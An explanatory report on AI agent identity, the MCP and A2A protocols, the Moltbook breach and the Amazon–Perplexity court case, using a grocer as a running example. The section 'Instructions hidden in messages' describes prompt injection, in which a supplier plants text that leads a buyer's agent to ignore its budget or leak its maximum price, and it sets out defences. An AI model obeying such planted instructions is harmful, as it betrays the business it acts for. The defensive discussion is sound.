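NIST is looking mainly at existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which creates and removes identities across several systems. It intends to produce a practice guide with a worked example built from commercial products. The project would focus on agents inside organisations and, at least at first, exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the grocer control its purchasing and bookkeeping agents, but not judge whether to trust an unknown seller offering half-price olive oil.

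The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST then began a blog series with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on why agents need a strong identity foundation. A vendor's summary, Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, describes shared passwords, tokens that never change and overly broad roles as old faults that agents' speed will make worse. In October the series turned to the design of identity systems with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

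Establishing agents' identities can be hard even within a single government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government still had no unified system for doing this across its agencies.

### Moltbook, a network with almost no identity checks

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could watch. Within days, accounts were discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. Agents registered with an API key, a secret string that software uses in place of a password. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), linking an agent to a human operator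 was optional.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser and found a key to its database within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is safe to expose if the database has rules about who may read which rows, but Moltbook's database had no such rules. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

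Anyone who found the key could read about 1.5 million agents' API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained kels for OpenAI's services. With an agent's API key, a stranger could post as that agent. Visitors could also change others' posts. Moltbook's first repair blocked only reading sensitive data, and Wiz was still able to edit a live post afterwards. Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last hole was closed by 01:00 the next day.

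The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple loop, and a person could post as an "agent" with a basic web request. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures don't show whether people or agents wrote the posts, because one person can own 88 agents that each write without further prompting.

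The exposure did not finish Moltbook. In March 2026 Meta acquired it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

### Who wrote the posts?

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from the timing of posts whether agents were acting on their own or at a person's prompting. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, whereas prompting would break the rhythm. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean, which is zero for perfectly regular posting. Accounts scoring below 0.5 were classified as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced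 group. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

The measure probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent runs every four hours and posts with probability p each time, depending on whether it finds anything worth discussing. The coefficient of variation is then √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half of its runs, without any human intervention, scores about 0.71 and isn't counted as autonomous. The measure can also mistake plain scripts for autonomous agents, because a script can keep to a timer just as well. Accounts in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although a four-hour cycle allows only six runs, so some of them may have followed a different timer.

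Li's main check on the method was a shutdown after the breach, when every agent had to log in again with its owner's help. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people's accounts came back first. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February to those accounts resuming first, because they needed no reconfiguration. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

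Li reports that none of six viral themes, including Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence because Li could use timing to classify the originators of only four of the themes. Four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would have a 51% chance of including none from the autonomous group. The evidence of automated flooding is stronger. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments that Li analysed, nearly all on one day, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

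De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active Moltbook accounts between January and October. They removed the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments. The remaining data closely resembled human social media in several ways. A few posts drew most of the comments, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. But a post with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Discussions also spread outwards instead of developing into long exchanges. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the whole network was a thin imitation of social life, without sustained exchange.

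De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents were, but argue that the volume of activity makes constant human intervention implausible. This is a good reason to doubt that people typed each comment by hand, but a weaker reason to doubt that they ran scripts or prompted their agents in bulk.

### Why weak identity weakens the research

Researchers studying how agents behave need to know which posts came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states as fact that on Moltbook "there are no human users in the interaction loop". Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, analysed 3,050 posts to study "the unique behavior of the agents themselves". If some of those posts came from people or marketing scripts, a finding about how agents socialise may actually be about advertising.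 Resemblance to human behaviour is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean either that agents form human-like societies or that humans were running the accounts.

Shared ownership also reduces the effective sample size. If each owner has m accounts whose behaviour has a correlation of r, the effective number of accounts for estimating an average is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 88 accounts per owner and a correlation of only 0.1, 1.5 million accounts provide as much information as about 155,000 independent ones. Researchers need to know which accounts share an owner to make this correction.

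Moltbook's record of its first days may be inaccurate, because anyone could then alter a post or publish under another agent's name. Signed posts would have helped with that, but they would not have shown who chose the words, because a person can write a text and have an agent sign it. Li suggests experiments in which the researchers know which agents somebody has prompted. These would at least show how often a method like Li's is wrong.

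### Public names, sealed names and no names

If every agent displayed its owner's name, a supplier could check a grocer's credit before selling, but rival shops could also see what the grocer buys. Chan and colleagues describe a compromise in which a trusted intermediary holds the name and reveals it only when necessary, as an internet provider may do in a criminal investigation. They do not specify who could ask for the name or on what grounds. If anyone with a complaint could get it, whistleblowers would have no protection, but requiring a court order would make the system of little use in a €400 dispute.

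There is a similar choice about where to keep the credentials. A central identity provider is convenient because the software is mature and the grocer can cancel everything in one place. But South and colleagues point out that the provider can also track which services each agent visits. The main alternative is verifiable credentials, signed statements that the grocer stores itself and shows directly to a supplier. The grocer can disclose only what a deal requires, such as the fact that a registered business is responsible for the agent, without giving the business's name. But it takes more work to make renewal and cancellation reliable on a large scale. South and colleagues expect hybrids to be the most practical, with verifiable credentials carried inside the login tokens that websites already accept.

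A forum like Moltbook needs to know when 88 accounts have one owner, but it doesn't need the owner's name. An identity provider could give each website a different code for the same person. Moltbook could then limit the number of agents per owner without learning who the owner was, and two websites could not match their records by comparing codes. This works only if people can't easily obtain several identities from the provider, so requiring only an email address is not enough. Money is at stake as well as research. One person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream machine-made music.

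Collecting identities creates risks too. Attackers could use a leaked log of agent IDs to find out which agents handle a lot of money and which websites those agents visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites. It therefore makes sense to ask for more identification only when the other side has more to lose. An agent that requests a price list needn't identify anyone, a prepaid order might need only a pseudonym, and a shop that wants €900 of fruit on credit should have to give its legal name.

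### What a valid credential leaves unproved

A fraudster can register a company, obtain valid credentials for its agent and take payment for tomatoes that don't exist. Identity binding helps the victims find the company, but the money may be gone by then. Certification can also provide some information about conduct if the certifier checks it, which TRUSTe did not always do.

Even an honest agent with valid credentials can misread its instructions. Suppose the grocer asks for citrus for the weekend, expecting mostly oranges and lemons, and the sub-agent spends the whole €800 on limes. Every check passes because limes are citrus, the total is within budget and the credential is valid. The supplier can prove that the grocer authorised the purchase, and the grocer is left with more limes than it can sell. South and colleagues acknowledge that a user reviewing machine-drafted permissions may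 miss such errors, and that the risk grows as the rules get longer. An attacker could also trick the model into drafting wider permissions than the user wanted. The user's signature would then not prove that they had understood the rules they approved.

Asking the grocer to confirm every order wouldn't solve this, because people who get constant requests start approving them without reading them. Captain Compliance calls a system that makes such constant requests a "pop-up farm". The grocer could instead have the agent ask only about orders that differ sharply from past ones. If the shop usually sells €60 of limes a week, the agent would ask about the €800 order, and the grocer would probably read the request.

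## Choosing the protocols agents use to communicate

A valid credential shows a supplier that an order is authorised, but the supplier's agent still has to understand the order. Two agents can agree at three levels. If they agree on format, each side's software can read the other's messages. If they agree on meaning, both take "30 crates of tomatoes" to mean the same quantity of the same fruit. If they agree on commitment, both know what a message obliges someone to do, so they know whether "we can do 30 crates on Friday" is a binding offer or just an answer to a question.

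There are two main protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools such as databases. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both, since A2A moved there in August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). A shared protocol saves a lot of work. Forty grocers and ten suppliers could need 400 custom connections, one for each pair, but with a shared protocol each of the 50 businesses only has to implement it once.

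### Ordering tomatoes over A2A

The exchange starts with an agent card, a file in which a supplier describes its agent. The grocer's agent looks for the card under a fixed name on the supplier's website, or gets it from a registry or its own settings. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data formats, lists what a card must contain, including a description of the agent, the skills it offers and the addresses where it accepts messages. For each address, the card gives a transport (the method for sending messages) and an A2A version. The supplier puts its preferred address first, and the grocer's agent uses the first one it supports. Suppliers can also offer a fuller card to customers who have logged in, which might include a skill for ordering on credit.

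The grocer's agent then sends a message asking for 30 crates of vine tomatoes by noon on Friday. The message has its own ID and one or more parts, each containing text, a file, a link or structured data. The supplier's agent can reply directly, as it might to a question about opening hours, or it can create a task. A task is a piece of work with an ID that both agents can refer to later. A context ID groups related tasks, so a complaint about the tomatoes can belong to the same conversation as the order.

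A task moves through these states:

| State | Meaning | In the grocer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The supplier's agent has the order |
| Working | The agent is processing it | It is checking stock |
| Input required | It needs more information | It asks whether plum tomatoes would do |
| Authorisation required | It needs credentials | It asks for proof that the agent may buy |
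| Completed | The task finished successfully | It sends a confirmation |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | The stock database is down |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | The grocer changed its mind in time |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | The supplier doesn't deliver to that street |

A ninth state covers tasks whose status is unknown. Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected tasks are closed. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that sending a new message to a closed task, or trying to cancel it, produces an error. By default, the grocer's agent gets no reply until the task closes or needs input, which is fine for a five-second answer but not for a twenty-minute job. For longer jobs, the agent can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier an address for notifications.

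The result arrives as an artifact, such as a confirmation with an order number and a price. If the grocer's agent sends a faulty request, such as one about a task that doesn't exist, it gets one of nine named errors instead.

If the connection drops after the supplier's agent has received the €900 order but before the grocer's agent gets a reply, the grocer's agent may send the order again. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the receiving agent to use the message ID to detect duplicates but doesn't require it. The grocer could end up with 60 crates and a bill for €1,800, although neither order exceeded €1,000. A more careful agent would first ask for a list of its recent tasks, an operation new in version 1.0, and resend the order only if it was missing.

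### Checking stock over MCP

A2A keeps each agent opaque to the other, so the grocer never sees the supplier's tools, memory or model. Behind the scenes, the supplier's agent probably uses MCP to check the stock:

1. It asks the program that controls the stock database, called an MCP server, for a list of its tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the inputs it accepts.
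2. The model picks a tool and calls it with inputs that fit the schema, such as a product code, a quantity of 30 and Friday's date.
3. The server returns a result, say 42 crates available. If the tool also has a schema for its output, the result must match it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, perhaps because it named a tool that doesn't exist, and a model is less likely to be able to fix it. A tool execution error comes with an explanation, such as that the delivery date must be in the future, so the model can correct the date and try again. If the tool needs more information partway through, the server requests it and the agent repeats the call with the answer included.

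The July 2026 version made MCP stateless, so the protocol no longer requires a server to remember earlier requests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows that an agent previously began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID that the agent had to include in every later request. A request failed if it reached a server that didn't recognise the ID. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so a supplier with several servers can send it to any of them. Anything that has to persist between requests, such as a shopping basket, gets its own ID, which the model has to include in each call.

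The grocer's agent could also use MCP to deal with the supplier directly, if the supplier offered tools for creating a basket and adding items. The grocer's agent would then do the shopping itself, step by step. With A2A, it hands over the job, and the supplier's agent can ask questions or decline. Rao Surapaneni, who co-wrote Google's A2A announcement, made a similar distinction in The Information's *Building the Internet of Agents*, describing MCP as working well for a single developer or department with full access to the data and tools, and A2A as a way to work across the boundaries between developers or departments.

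For weekly orders from a fixed price list, MCP is probably enough. A2A is better suited to haggling, or to jobs where the supplier has to make decisions. The difference has narrowed, though, because MCP now has an extension for long-running tasks.

### What the two protocols settle

| Level | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Settled | Settled |
| Meaning | Partly: the schema fixes names and types, and a description in ordinary language explains the rest | Partly: task states have shared definitions, but the content of messages doesn't |
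| Commitment | Not settled | Not settled |

Two agents can use the same message format and still interpret a message differently. Suppose a grocer's agent and a supplier's agent agree on an order for 30 crates at €30 each, but the grocer's crate holds 6 kg and the supplier's holds 5 kg. The grocer expects 180 kg at €5 per kilogram and gets 150 kg at €6. Neither agent's software reports an error, because 30 is a valid number of crates. The businesses could avoid this by using a shared product code that specifies the weight.

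Commitments are harder to recognize because A2A uses the same operation to send a question, an offer or an acceptance. Software can identify a message's sender and task, but somebody has to read the text to know whether it makes a promise. A trade association could address this with an A2A extension that defines separate offer and acceptance messages. Payment protocols already address part of the problem.

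### Messages defined by beliefs

Researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s, and their first solution was to define messages by what the sender believes and wants. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US research programme early in the decade. Each KQML message had a label for what the sender was doing, such as telling, asking or advertising a service. In 1997 a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, published a successor called FIPA-ACL, which gave each label a definition in formal logic. Slightly simplified, the rule for informing a receiver r that p is true was:

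- Before sending, the sender s must satisfy B(s, p) ∧ ¬B(s, B(r, p) ∨ B(r, ¬p)).
- The intended effect is B(r, p).

B(s, p) means that s believes p. The sender must therefore believe p and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it.

Suppose the supplier's agent informs the grocer's agent that 30 crates are in stock when there are none. Under this rule, the supplier's agent broke the protocol only if it didn't believe its own message. The grocer can't check that, because the supplier won't let it inspect the agent. If the agent is built on a language model, even the supplier can't simply look up what it believes.

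Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, criticised this approach in a 1998 article, "Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles". Singh observed that agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still couldn't communicate. Outsiders couldn't test whether an agent complied with a standard that referred to its private mental states. Singh proposed defining communication by its public, social effects instead. Singh, Pınar Yolum and others later developed protocols in which messages create and change commitments that anyone with a record of the messages can track.

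Definitions based on beliefs can still work if one team builds all the agents and makes them sincere, as might happen inside the grocer's own shop. They fail between businesses that don't trust each other. A2A avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to beliefs, but it also lacks a useful feature of FIPA-ACL, separate message types for making and accepting a proposal.

### One commitment from offer to delivery

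In these protocols, a commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, promise)

The debtor owes it to the creditor to make the promise true if the condition becomes true. Suppose that at 10:00 on Tuesday the supplier's agent offers 30 crates for €900, delivered by noon on Friday, and keeps the offer open until 17:00. The offer creates

C(supplier, grocer, the grocer accepts by 17:00 on Tuesday, 30 crates arrive by noon on Friday)

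When the grocer's agent accepts at 11:00, the supplier's commitment becomes unconditional. The acceptance also creates a commitment in the other direction:

C(grocer, supplier, 30 crates arrive by noon on Friday, the grocer pays €900 within 14 days)

The table follows both commitments alongside the A2A task, with two possible endings.

| Event | Supplier's commitment | Grocer's commitment | A2A task |
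|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00: offer | Created, conditional | None | Input required |
| Tuesday 11:00: acceptance | Unconditional | Created, conditional | Completed |
| Ending A, Friday 11:20: 30 crates arrive | Discharged | Unconditional, €900 due | Completed |
| Ending B, Friday noon: no crates | Violated | Lapsed, nothing due | Completed |

In ending A, the grocer discharges its own commitment by paying on time. If the grocer had never accepted, the offer would have lapsed at 17:00 without any violation.

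The A2A task is "completed" in both endings because the supplier's agent treated the task as finished once it had confirmed the order. The specification would also have allowed the agent to keep the task in the "working" state until the tomatoes arrived. A grocer who used the task state to decide when to pay could therefore pay for tomatoes that never came.

The two sides also have to word their commitments precisely. If 24 crates arrive, the supplier has violated the commitment above, even though it delivered 80% of the order. If the two sides want partial deliveries to count, they could write 30 commitments of one crate each. The supplier would then discharge 24 and violate six.

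The grocer can work out that the supplier violated its commitment using only the messages and a trustworthy record of deliveries, without knowing anything about the supplier's agent. But somebody with authority must still award compensation and settle disputes about what was in the crates.

### Structured data or ordinary language

Structured data puts each fact in a named field, such as a quantity of 30 and a price of €30. A short program can multiply the two and compare the result with the €1,000 limit. An order for "the usual, but a bit more" needs a model to interpret it, and the models at each end may interpret it differently. Ordinary language is better for information that has no field, such as "last week's tomatoes were bruised, so please send firmer ones".

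Both protocols let agents combine ordinary language with structured data. It therefore makes sense for agents to negotiate in ordinary language and put the final order in structured data, with a field for every term that somebody might later dispute. Marro and others describe a similar method for frequent exchanges, in which agents talk first and then agree on a format.

Mixing text and structured data in a message creates a problem if the two disagree. Suppose an order is for 30 crates in the text but 33 in the quantity field. The 33 crates cost €990, which is still within the limit, so the limit check would not catch the discrepancy. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tools returning structured data repeat it as text, to help older software. If a faulty server returned different numbers in the two places, a model reading the text and a program reading the data would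 act on different numbers. The grocer and its suppliers should agree in advance which version counts.

### How many businesses use MCP and A2A

MCP is very widely used. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because a company that automatically rebuilds its software 100 times a day can account for 3,000 downloads a month.

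Figures for actual use are more informative. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that tool calls by ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, so they almost doubled every month on average. Without the January number, we can't tell how large use was. At honeycomb.io, a company quoted in the July release announcement, agents made nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries.

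A2A has many supporters, but there is less evidence that businesses use it. The Linux Foundation, its previous host, counted more than 150 supporting organisations, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support it in their cloud services. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms (23%) used it. With so few firms, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%, even if the 22 were a random sample of AI firms.

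MCP is also ahead in advertising, where agents buy and sell ad space. PPC Land reported that the industry's agent registry reached ten entries in March, and that all five newcomers, including Amazon, used MCP. Reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries.

None of these figures measures how many tasks pass between agents of different businesses, which is what the grocer most wants to know. An agent can use tools without communicating with another agent, so the greater use of MCP fits Reid and colleagues' finding that companies rarely connected agents deliberately.

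Other protocols are competing with these two. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several, including three abbreviated ACP, and quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter describing a "land grab". One of the three, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025. A small grocer can't influence this contest much, so it should probably use whatever its main suppliers support and keep its product codes and order terms separate from the protocol so that it can switch later.

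### Claims that nobody has checked

An agent card is the supplier's description of its agent. A signature on the card can show who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is accurate. According to Google Cloud, a skill listed on a card is "largely a descriptive concept". Ghumare tells developers that the examples in a card are closer to product copy than documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to make the examples sound impressive.

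Some claims are easy to test. If a card lists support for live status updates, the grocer's agent can request one and see whether it arrives. A claim to deliver by 6:00 every morning takes much longer to check. A supplier that is on time only 80% of the time has a 33% chance of making five punctual deliveries in a row, so a short trial can mislead the grocer.

MCP tools have the same weakness. A tool can come with hints about its behaviour, including whether it only reads data or could make destructive changes. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that these hints may not match what the tool does, and that clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. If the server gives no hints, the client assumes by default that the tool might make destructive changes. But a dishonest supplier could label a tool that places orders as read-only, and an agent that relied on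 the label might call it without asking the grocer.

### Two versions of the same protocol

A2A changed a great deal between version 0.3 and version 1.0, which its developers froze in March 2026. For example, the status "completed" became "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". If the grocer's software still looks for the old word, it may fail to detect that its order has gone through and could order again from someone else. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide to migrating between the versions, notes that the JavaScript software kit reached 1.0 four months after the freeze, so both versions were bound to be in use for a while.

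A2A has a safeguard against this. Each request should state its protocol version, and an agent that doesn't support that version must return an error. If a request states no version, the receiving agent must treat it as 0.3. Suppliers can also support both versions and list both on their cards.

Extensions can cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the grocer's agent uses an extension to add the condition "cancel if late" to an order. If the supplier's agent doesn't support the extension, the A2A Protocol specification recommends that it ignore the extension and carry on, unless the supplier's card marks it as required. This keeps older software working, but it leaves the grocer believing it has a right to cancel, when the supplier's agent never processed that condition. The grocer's agent should therefore treat the condition as agreed only if the supplier's confirmation repeats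 it.

### Lost context

Agents can also forget what they agreed earlier. Suppose that on Monday the grocer's agent tells the supplier's agent to send only organic produce this month. A2A allows agents to delete old conversations on their own schedule, so by Thursday the instruction may be gone, and the supplier's agent may fill an order for 30 crates of tomatoes with non-organic ones. Repeating "organic" in every order adds a few words but avoids the problem.

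With MCP, the model has to carry the ID of a shopping basket from one call to the next. If it confuses two IDs, the tomatoes end up in the wrong basket. The specification recommends that the server respond to an expired ID with a clear error, so the model can create a new basket. The server should also check on every call that the basket belongs to the caller, because an ID is "not evidence", in the Agentic AI Foundation's words, that an agent may use the basket. Otherwise, a rival shop that learned the ID could add 50 crates of melons to the grocer's order.

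### Instructions hidden in messages

Language models don't reliably separate information from instructions. A supplier could use a product description to instruct a buyer's agent to ignore its budget or reveal the highest price it would pay. Such instructions could also appear in an agent card, a message, a tool description or a file. Format checks don't catch them because the text containing them is well formed, and a signature shows only who sent it.

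Structured data reduces the danger, since a field that accepts only a number can't contain a sentence, but most order forms also have a field for notes. The grocer could have a separate program pass only the structured fields to the agent that places orders. This would stop many attacks, but the agent would miss a genuine note that the tomatoes are bruised. An employee or a second agent that can't buy anything could read the notes instead.

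Spending limits enforced outside the model still hold if an attack succeeds, but they don't protect secrets. If the agent knows that the grocer would pay up to €35 a crate, a hostile message might get it to reveal that figure. The supplier could then raise its price from €30 to €35, adding €150 to the cost of 30 crates. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users what an agent is about to send to a tool, which could catch such a leak, but few grocers will read every message. It is safer to keep the maximum price in the program that checks orders, so that the agent learns only whether an offer is acceptable. Even then, a supplier could find the limit by trying one price after another, so the program should also restrict how many offers it will check.

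## Deciding which agents may use a website or service

Suppose a customer of the grocer's web shop gives an agent a password, a card number and a budget, and sends it to buy the week's vegetables. The grocer hasn't agreed to deal with the agent. The grocer may worry that it will obey instructions hidden in a product review, or may want customers to see this week's offers themselves. The agent therefore needs permission from the site's operator as well as from the user, and a delegation token proves only that the user has given permission.

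When the two permissions conflict, better credentials can't settle which should prevail. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating this question in US courts since November 2025.

### Telling agents apart

Most sites start with terms of service, the contract that a customer accepts when opening an account. An online grocer's terms, for example, could ban agents or allow only those that identify themselves. To enforce either rule, the grocer has to know which visitors are agents.

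The oldest label is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser or other program whenever it requests a page. The program's developer can write anything in it. Chrome's string still begins with "Mozilla/5.0" because in the 1990s some websites sent their best pages only to Netscape's browser, which used that name, so rival browsers copied it.

Under Web Bot Auth, a protocol that engineers have been developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an agent signs its requests. The agent's developer publishes the public key on its own website, where any site can fetch it to check the signature. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it on another site or after it expires.

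A site can also open a separate channel for agents, such as an MCP server with tools for searching the stock and placing orders. The agent can log in there with a token that grants limited access instead of the customer's password.

| Instrument | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | What the customer agreed to | Whether a visitor is an agent, or whether its developer agreed to anything |
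| User-agent string | What the software calls itself | Whether that is true |
| Web Bot Auth | Whose key signed the request | What the customer allowed, or how the agent will behave |
| Separate channel | What an agent can do inside the channel | Whether other agents are using the pages meant for people |

Web Bot Auth is better suited to agents that run on their developer's servers, because the private key can stay there. If the agent is part of a browser on the customer's laptop, anyone with a copy of the browser could try to extract the key and use it to sign requests from other software. The developer could keep the key on its servers and send the laptop a signature for each request, but it would then learn which sites the customer's agent visits.

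### Amazon's demand and Perplexity's refusal

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a digest of the appeal ruling, Amazon said this identification would have allowed it to block the Assistant.

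According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. The complaint also alleges that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, without success. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It argued that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025).

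On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, and permission from users was not enough. Law360 reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had paused the order. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August.

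### Who "accesses" the store

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or beyond what it had authorised, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeal turned on the word "accessed", so the court looked at how the Assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

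1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers reply with an instruction for the page, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, but Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because those servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in the user's address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

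The court agreed with Perplexity. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, which means a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity doesn't enter them. Because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, they also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

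Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, but the judges expected users to blame the Assistant they had chosen. The court also found the evidence of cybersecurity risks limited.

The Ninth Circuit had earlier held a company liable under the CFAA, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the opinion dealt mainly with authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

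The court drew a clear line, but oddly, the ruling's protection may depend on where the browser runs, even if the customer makes the same request and receives the same goods. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, its computers would be contacting Amazon's, and the ruling might not protect the company. A grocer whose purchasing agent runs on a hosting company's servers can't assume that the ruling covers that arrangement.

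### What the court left undecided

The court didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough to authorise an agent's access, because it found that Perplexity had accessed nothing. According to ZwillGen, the judges also didn't consider whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss, and they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself "access" a site. The ruling covered only a temporary order, so the case went back to the district court.

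According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms could matter a great deal. When LinkedIn tried to stop the company hiQ from collecting data from its site, the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

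Amazon may find contract law harder to use, because the people who accept its terms are customers opening accounts. It would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms, or use another theory, such as wrongful interference with those contracts. Otherwise its claim might be against those customers. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if websites rely more on contractual barriers, people could incur serious liability simply by not checking the terms of every site they visit. But he asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has clearly refused agents, since operators need that power to fend off attacks.

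On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If the statement was about the route Comet's traffic takes, the accusation could reopen the question that decided the appeal.

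### Security, advertising and the user's choice

Amazon has real security concerns. An agent logged in as a customer may be able to see addresses and past orders and spend money, and a dishonest seller could try to steer it with a product listing. Amazon raised similar objections in September when it blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Customers cannot easily check which company is right.

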